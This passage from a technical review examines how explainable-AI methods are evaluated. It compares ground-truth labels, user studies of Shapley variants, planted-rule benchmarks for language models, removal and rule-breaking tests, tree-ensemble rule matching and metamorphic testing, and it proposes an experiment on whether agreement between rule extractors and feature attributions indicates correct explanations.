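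When people can supply labels, the labels describe the task rather than the model. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes the features that determine the right answer in the data from those that influence a model's prediction. An explanation that correctly identifies a shortcut the model has learned will score badly against human labels. *Towards a Unified Evaluation of Explanation Methods without Ground Truth* (2019) argues that, strictly speaking, nobody can annotate the true explanation of a deep network, because annotators have to assume that the network has learned nothing irrelevant.

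Human labels can agree more with the less faithful of two explainers. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, studied decision models, which are language models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. One explainer, leave-one-out, deletes each word in turn and records how far the probability of the chosen answer falls. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, human annotators had highlighted 59.1% of leave-one-out's top words, slightly more than the 56.5% for Kernel SHAP. But Kernel SHAP did clearly better when Delaunay removed or kept whole groups of top-ranked words and measured the effect on the model.

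### Good scores and useful explanations

User studies measure whether explanations help people, so they don't need labels, but they are fairly rare. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of about 300 papers that proposed new explainers. One in seven included a user study, and one in three offered only anecdotes.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, April 2026) is an unusually large study of how standard metrics relate to usefulness. It compared eight versions of Shapley values, which differ in how they fill in absent features. Thirty-seven people, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. They decided whether each case was risky and rated their confidence and the clarity of any explanation shown. Some reviews had no explanation, for comparison.

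The table shows four of the eight versions. The deletion score measures how slowly the model's confidence falls as features are removed in order of importance, so lower is better. The insertion score measures how quickly confidence recovers as they are added back, so higher is better. The last three columns are odds ratios, where 1 means no effect. The clarity ratio is relative to the average explanation, and the other two are relative to no explanation.

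| How absent features are filled in | Deletion | Insertion | Clarity | Confidence | Correct decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Set to zero | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| Drawn from cases with chosen model outputs | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 |
| Each drawn separately from the data | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Drawn from similar cases (conditional) | 0.16 | 0.77 | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |

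People found two versions least clear, the one with the best deletion score and the one with the best insertion score. That the two scores favour different versions adds experimental evidence to the proof by Shanklin and colleagues that such tests can reverse each other's rankings. When Oliveira e Silva and colleagues looked at individual cases, they found that none of the standard metrics was associated with higher clarity or confidence, and that people were less confident when an explanation concentrated on fewer features.

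No version reliably improved decisions, but conditional Shapley values raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58%. An explanation that makes analysts more confident but no more accurate could do harm. A moderate effect on accuracy is still possible, though, because the standard error for conditional values implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.68 to 1.44 for the odds ratio of a correct decision.

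These results concern usefulness, and a faithful explanation can still be confusing. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) separates the requirement that an explanation reflect the model's reasoning from the requirement that it help people understand the model better. Agreement between surrogate rules and feature attributions could be evidence only that an explanation meets the first requirement.

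### Models whose rules are known

The most direct substitute for human judgement is a model that researchers write themselves. In 2021 Guidotti built classifiers out of rules instead of training them, so he knew which features mattered for each prediction. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues object that this works only for explainers that rely on inputs and outputs, because a hand-written rule has no gradients or hidden layers to examine. The method can therefore test anchors, LIME and Kernel SHAP, but not decompositional rule extractors.

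Logistic regression is another option, since its coefficients are known. *OpenXAI* (2022) compared explanations with those coefficients on 1,000 test cases, using the six measures that Krishna and colleagues had proposed. The plain gradient scored a perfect 1 on all six, while random explanations had a feature agreement of 0.155. However, the perfect score was guaranteed. If *p* is the predicted probability and $\beta_i$ is the coefficient of feature *i*, then

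$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i}=p(1-p)\,\beta_i.$$

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is positive and the same for every feature, so ranking the features by gradient gives the same order as ranking them by coefficient.

Rawal and colleagues also object to using the same coefficients as the right answer for every prediction. A feature can have a large coefficient but contribute nothing to a particular prediction because its value is zero. And the six measures use only ranks and signs, so they can't distinguish a model with coefficients of 0.99 and 0.01 from one with 0.99 and 0.98, although the second feature matters far less in the first model.

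More realistic tests train a model on data generated by a known rule, but the model may not learn that rule, as with the XOR network that departed from its formula. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) shows a trained network whose behaviour doesn't match the importance scores built into its data. An explainer's low score in such a test may therefore be due to the model.

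To deal with this problem, Delaunay first checked whether the models followed the rule. The benchmark, published in November 2026, has 300 routine clinical notes, most of which contain code words such as "saffron". An instruction tells the model to classify a note as an emergency if a particular code word appears, if either of two words appears, or if both do. Models with at least three billion parameters followed the instruction in 85 to 96% of cases. The second-smallest model, with 0.8 billion, followed it only sometimes. The smallest, with 0.4 billion, followed it in none of the multiple-choice questions and 7% of the yes-or-no questions, so explanations of its answers would be of little use for judging the explainers.

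Delaunay then explained only predictions where the model had followed the rule. The table gives the share of top-ranked words that were code words.

| Rule | Leave-one-out | LIME | Kernel SHAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One code word | 0.95–1.00 | 0.95–1.00 | 0.95–1.00 |
| Either of two words | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Any of three words | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Both of two words | 0.96–0.97 | 0.96–0.97 | 0.96–0.97 |

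Leave-one-out fails on the either-or rules because when one code word is removed, the other keeps the probability high. In Delaunay's illustration, removing one of two redundant cues lowers the log-odds of the answer from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability falls only from 0.989 to 0.943. A change that small is hard to distinguish from the effects of removing irrelevant words. LIME has trouble with the same rules, so agreement between LIME and leave-one-out would be poor evidence that either explanation is correct here.

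Even when attributions identify the right words, they don't show how the words combine. Delaunay gave other language models an explanation and asked them to predict a decision model's answers to 55 new notes. The best model got 44 right both without an explanation and with SHAP scores. It got 54 right when the explanation also showed whether pairs of words were redundant or worked only together. On the ten notes that contained just one word of a required pair, its score rose from zero to ten. A rule would have expressed these relationships directly with "and" or "or".

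The planted rules are much simpler than most of what a model learns, so a method that finds them may not find more complex patterns. Sovrano, who planted biases in language models to test RuleSHAP, also ran the method on models without planted rules. These had no known answer to compare with, so Sovrano tested whether the patterns held on new topics. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rules' effects kept the same direction 97% of the time on average. Holding on new topics makes a pattern more credible, but a feature that is only correlated with the real cause could pass the same test.

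### Removing features and watching the output

Removal tests work on any model. In the version Jethani and colleagues describe, an analyst keeps only the top 1% of features, then the top 2%, and so on, and measures how well the model predicts at each step. Performance should recover sooner when the explanation is better.

A model may do badly on an input with most of its features missing simply because it wasn't trained on such inputs. Some researchers therefore train a new model on the reduced inputs, but then a bad explainer can score well. Suppose an explainer highlights the first word of every positive review and the last word of every negative one. The new model can learn to tell the reviews apart by the position of the remaining word, which gives the explainer an excellent score. Jethani and colleagues instead train a single model on inputs with random features hidden and use it to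 test every explainer. The score then depends partly on how well this model approximates the original.

Explanations can also leak the answer. SHAP and LIME score features for a particular class, so features that count against that class rank low and are removed first. Jethani and colleagues give the example of a discharge summary that says a patient "denies chest pain". The model puts the chance of readmission at 55%, but without the word "denies" it might be 80%. If the patient was readmitted, the shortened note predicts the outcome better than the full one. Jethani and colleagues proved that this can happen when the explainer knows the correct answer, and they observed it with popular explainers on clinical data.

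Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use removal to define the right answer itself. They build on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial bird pictures in which a program can take away a beak or a wing without leaving an unnatural gap. The true importance of part *j* is

$$g_j=f(x)-f(x\setminus S_j),$$

the change in the model's output when that part, $S_j$, disappears. They extended the method to tables and time series and found significant limitations in nine widely used explainers.

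This definition has the same weakness as leave-one-out. Suppose a model outputs 1 when either of two features is present, and both are. Removing either one leaves the output at 1, so the formula gives each feature an importance of 0, and an explainer that correctly named both would get a lower score.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also cite four studies that tested the metrics themselves. The studies examined different sets of metrics, but all found that many widely used ones were unreliable or changed with the experimental settings.

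### Breaking a rule's conditions

In its catalogue, DFKI credits a similar test for rules to Pornprasit and colleagues (2021). The analyst takes a case that the rule covers, changes it so that it no longer meets the rule's conditions, and runs the model again. One version of the test counts how often the predicted class changes, and another adds up the changes in predicted probability.

This test would catch the earlier rule that used overdraft fees in place of missed payments, an error that fidelity misses.

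But the test can also rank a wrong rule above a right one. The table shows the results when an analyst breaks the conditions of the correct three-condition rule one at a time, first for the applicant with 13 points, then for the same applicant asking for 25,000 dollars, which adds a point.

| Condition broken | 12,000-dollar loan | 25,000-dollar loan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed payments | 7 points, approve | 8 points, approve |
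| Debts | 7 points, approve | 8 points, approve |
| Income | 9 points, approve | 10 points, deny |

For the smaller loan, every change reverses the decision, as it should. For the larger loan, raising the income doesn't reverse it because the short credit history and large loan are enough to keep the total at 10. The rule is still exact, but only two of its three conditions pass. The shorter rule, which leaves out income, gets a perfect score because both its conditions pass, yet those conditions are worth only 8 points and can't guarantee a denial. Averaging the drop in points doesn't fix this, since the correct rule averages 5.3 and the shorter one averages 6.

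The test checks whether each condition is necessary, while precision measures whether the conditions together are sufficient. An analyst who measured both would see that the shorter rule is incomplete.

### Testing without artificial inputs

Removing features and breaking rules both require inputs that may never occur. Rawal and colleagues argue that an evaluation should not depend on how a model treats such inputs, partly because a dishonest developer can exploit them. A model can discriminate against real applicants but not against the artificial variants that LIME and SHAP generate. The explanations will then show the protected feature as unimportant, and a removal test that uses similar variants may give the same result.

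This is the last of their three principles. The other two are that a metric should be able to rate different explanations highest for different cases and for different models. In their analysis, the six measures from Krishna and colleagues fail both of those when they compare explanations with a fixed right answer, and removal tests fail the principle about artificial inputs. The objection to a fixed answer applies less to rule-attribution agreement, because both the rules and the attributions can change with the case and the model.

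Their own metric, AXE, uses only real data. It measures how well the model's output can be predicted from only the features that an explanation ranks highest. They used it to detect explanations that concealed the use of a protected feature. A follow-up paper, *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026), reports that models with identical predictions can lead both explainers and other metrics to accept false explanations.

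AXE's weakness is that it measures prediction, and a feature can predict an output without causing it. In the earlier example, the model outputs *x*₁, but *x*₂ alone predicts the output in 98% of cases because the two features are nearly always equal. An explanation that named only *x*₂ would score almost as well as the true one. If the two features were always equal in the data, AXE could not distinguish them. A removal test could distinguish them by creating an input where they differ, but AXE is designed to avoid such inputs.

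### Comparing rules with a forest's own branches

Random forests and other tree ensembles allow a more direct check because their conditions are readable. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (Bonasera and Carrizosa, 2024) proposes two measures. The first is the share of trees that have at least one condition, including its threshold, in common with the extracted rules. The second, stricter measure is the share of trees that contain one of the rules as a path from root to leaf.

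They compared their own extractor with three others on 14 classification datasets. Each forest had 500 trees with at most two conditions per path, and each extractor could return at most four rules. They also measured fidelity and a form of rule-attribution agreement. The agreement measure was the F1 score between the features in the rules and the top 5% of features in the forest's own importance ranking, which is high only if the rules include most of the top features and few others.

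| Extractor | Outputs that differ from the forest's | F1 with top features | Trees sharing a condition | Trees sharing a path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bonasera and Carrizosa | 10.7% | 0.546 | 35.5% | 2.1% |
| RuleFit | 9.7% | 0.259 | 17.8% | 0.8% |
| SIRUS | 5.4% | 0.571 | 6.4% | 0.6% |
| NodeHarvest | 17.9% | 0.152 | 11.2% | 0.5% |

SIRUS had the best fidelity and agreement, but its rules shared conditions with the fewest trees, about 32 out of 500. Someone choosing an extractor by fidelity and agreement would therefore pick SIRUS, even though the new method's rules matched the forest's branches best.

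Neither choice is clearly right. Bonasera and Carrizosa's extractor looks for rules whose conditions recur throughout the forest, so its high score for shared conditions partly reflects how it selects rules. SIRUS restricts thresholds to a few values, and a condition with a slightly different threshold may count as a mismatch even if it has almost the same effect.

Another problem is that the agreement scores reward rules with very few conditions, and Bonasera and Carrizosa note that SIRUS tends to produce such rules. In ten of the 14 datasets, the top 5% amounts to fewer than two features. If only one feature counts as important, rules that use it alone get an F1 of 1, while rules that add two other features get 0.5, even if the forest also uses those features.

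The comparison also works only for tree ensembles. A neural network has no list of conditions to match.

### Tests across equally accurate models

Software testers often face programs whose correct output nobody knows. One solution is metamorphic testing, which checks whether outputs change in the expected way when inputs change. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, June 2026) applied it to SHAP and LIME explanations of equally accurate models.

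They trained 85 models on each of two datasets, California Housing and Wine Quality, and kept those whose error was within 15% of the best. This left 16 models for housing and 27 for wine. They then shifted one feature at a time by a fixed amount and checked five expectations. The table shows how often each one failed.

| Expectation | Housing, SHAP | Housing, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
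| The top feature moves the output more than the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| If two models have the same top feature, shifting it moves both outputs in the same direction | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| If their top features differ, each model responds more to its own | 76% | 72% | 66% | too few cases |
| Features with scores near zero have little effect | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| The effects of the top two features are in proportion to their scores | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

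The housing results in the third row are the most worrying because their failure rate is close to chance. If a coin flip decided each model's response, both models in a pair would pass a quarter of the time, so the failure rate would be 75%. When SHAP gave two models different top features, the difference rarely reflected how the models behaved. Spieker and colleagues suggest that such differences often come from the explainer.

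A failed expectation doesn't prove that an explanation is wrong. Shifting one feature at a time misses redundant features, and Spieker and colleagues point out that a feature with a low score may still matter through its interactions with others.

Passing a consistency test can also be misleading. On the wine data, LIME named the same top feature for all 27 models on nearly every test case. This looks consistent, but LIME may be unable to detect differences between the models. Spieker and colleagues leave open whether that feature really dominates. A rule extractor that always used the same feature would look just as consistent.

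The choice of models may explain part of the result. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) made 93,510 comparisons on 24 datasets and concluded that model type is the main reason models with the same predictions get different attributions. All the models that Spieker and colleagues kept were built from decision trees, so their explanations were less likely to differ. A stricter test would include equally accurate models of other types.

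### Fidelity depends on where it is measured

Burger's experiment with a neural network, described earlier, showed that a good average can hide larger errors near the explained point. If a neighbourhood consists of regions $A_1,\dots,A_K$, the overall error is

$$D=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mu(A_k)\,D_k,$$

where $\mu(A_k)$ is the share of test cases in region *k* and $D_k$ is the average error there. Burger's surrogates had the following errors at different distances from the explained point.

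| Distance from the explained point | Share of test cases | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 |
| Above 0.7 | 78.3% | 0.044 |

Weighting each region equally would raise the overall error from 0.054 to 0.079 without changing the surrogates. The surrogates' probabilities were off by 0.19 on average at the points whose predictions they were supposed to explain.

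In Burger's LIME experiment, described earlier, how much the explanation changed depended on the sampling. When he drew a new sample in the same way and refitted LIME's surrogate, the feature with the largest coefficient changed in 8% of cases. When he also broke the links between features by shuffling their values, it changed in 20.4% of cases. The mean squared error on held-out data was 0.0064 for the new sample and 0.0066 with shuffling. A feature agreement score based on the top feature could drop from 1 to 0 while fidelity barely changed.

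### An experiment that would test agreement

None of these tests shows whether agreement indicates a correct explanation, but together they suggest how to find out. Researchers would start with many models whose rules they know, some hand-written and others trained and shown to follow a planted rule. The set should include correlated features and either-or rules, because explainers are most likely to fail on these.

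For each model, the researchers would run several rule extractors and several attribution methods. For each rule, they would record its fidelity in a stated region, its chance-corrected agreement with the attributions, and whether it contains the right features. When an either-or rule gives two sufficient reasons for a prediction, a surrogate rule that names either one should count as right. Rules derived from an attribution ranking need a separate analysis because they agree with that ranking by construction.

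The comparison has to hold fidelity fixed. Suppose a study produced these results for 1,000 rules.

| Fidelity | Agreement | Rules | Rules with the right features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | High | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| High | Low | 100 | 80 (80%) |
| Low | High | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| Low | Low | 400 | 120 (30%) |

Overall, 70% of the rules with high agreement have the right features, compared with 40% of the rules with low agreement. But among rules with similar fidelity, those with high and low agreement are equally likely to have the right features, so agreement would not help an analyst who already knew the fidelity.

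With real data, researchers could fit a model such as

$$\log\frac{P(\text{right})}{1-P(\text{right})}=a+b\cdot\text{fidelity}+c\cdot\text{agreement},$$

with further terms for the model being explained and the explainers. Agreement is informative if *c* is clearly above zero. It would also be worth adding the result of the rule-breaking test, which is cheap, to see whether agreement still helped.

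The study would need about 290 rules in each group, at each level of fidelity, to distinguish a success rate of 80% from one of 70% by the usual statistical standards. It would also need many models, because rules for the same model tend to succeed or fail together.

Nobody appears to have published this experiment, but researchers have treated agreement as a good sign. *XALIGN* (2026), a tool for comparing rules with SHAP and LIME scores, presents agreement as a practical indicator of robustness and supports this with case studies. *Towards a Unified Evaluation of Explanation Methods without Ground Truth* says that explanations shared by several methods are usually robust but don't always reflect the truth about a network.

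Some existing studies have part of the data needed to test whether explainers are right more often when they agree. Lopardo and Garreau compared Anchors and LIME on text models with known word contributions, but they did not report this. Sovrano's tests with planted rules come closer, since they recorded both the extracted rules and the SHAP rankings. In the 15 one-feature cases described earlier, SHAP was right in six and RuleSHAP in ten, but these totals don't show how the successes overlapped. Agreement would look valuable if RuleSHAP was right in all six cases where SHAP was right and in four of the other nine, but harmful if it was right in only one of the six and in all of the other nine.

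Results for each case would show which of these happened, although 15 cases would be too few for a general conclusion. Delaunay has released the planted-rule cases, code and outputs, so another researcher could add rule extractors to that benchmark.
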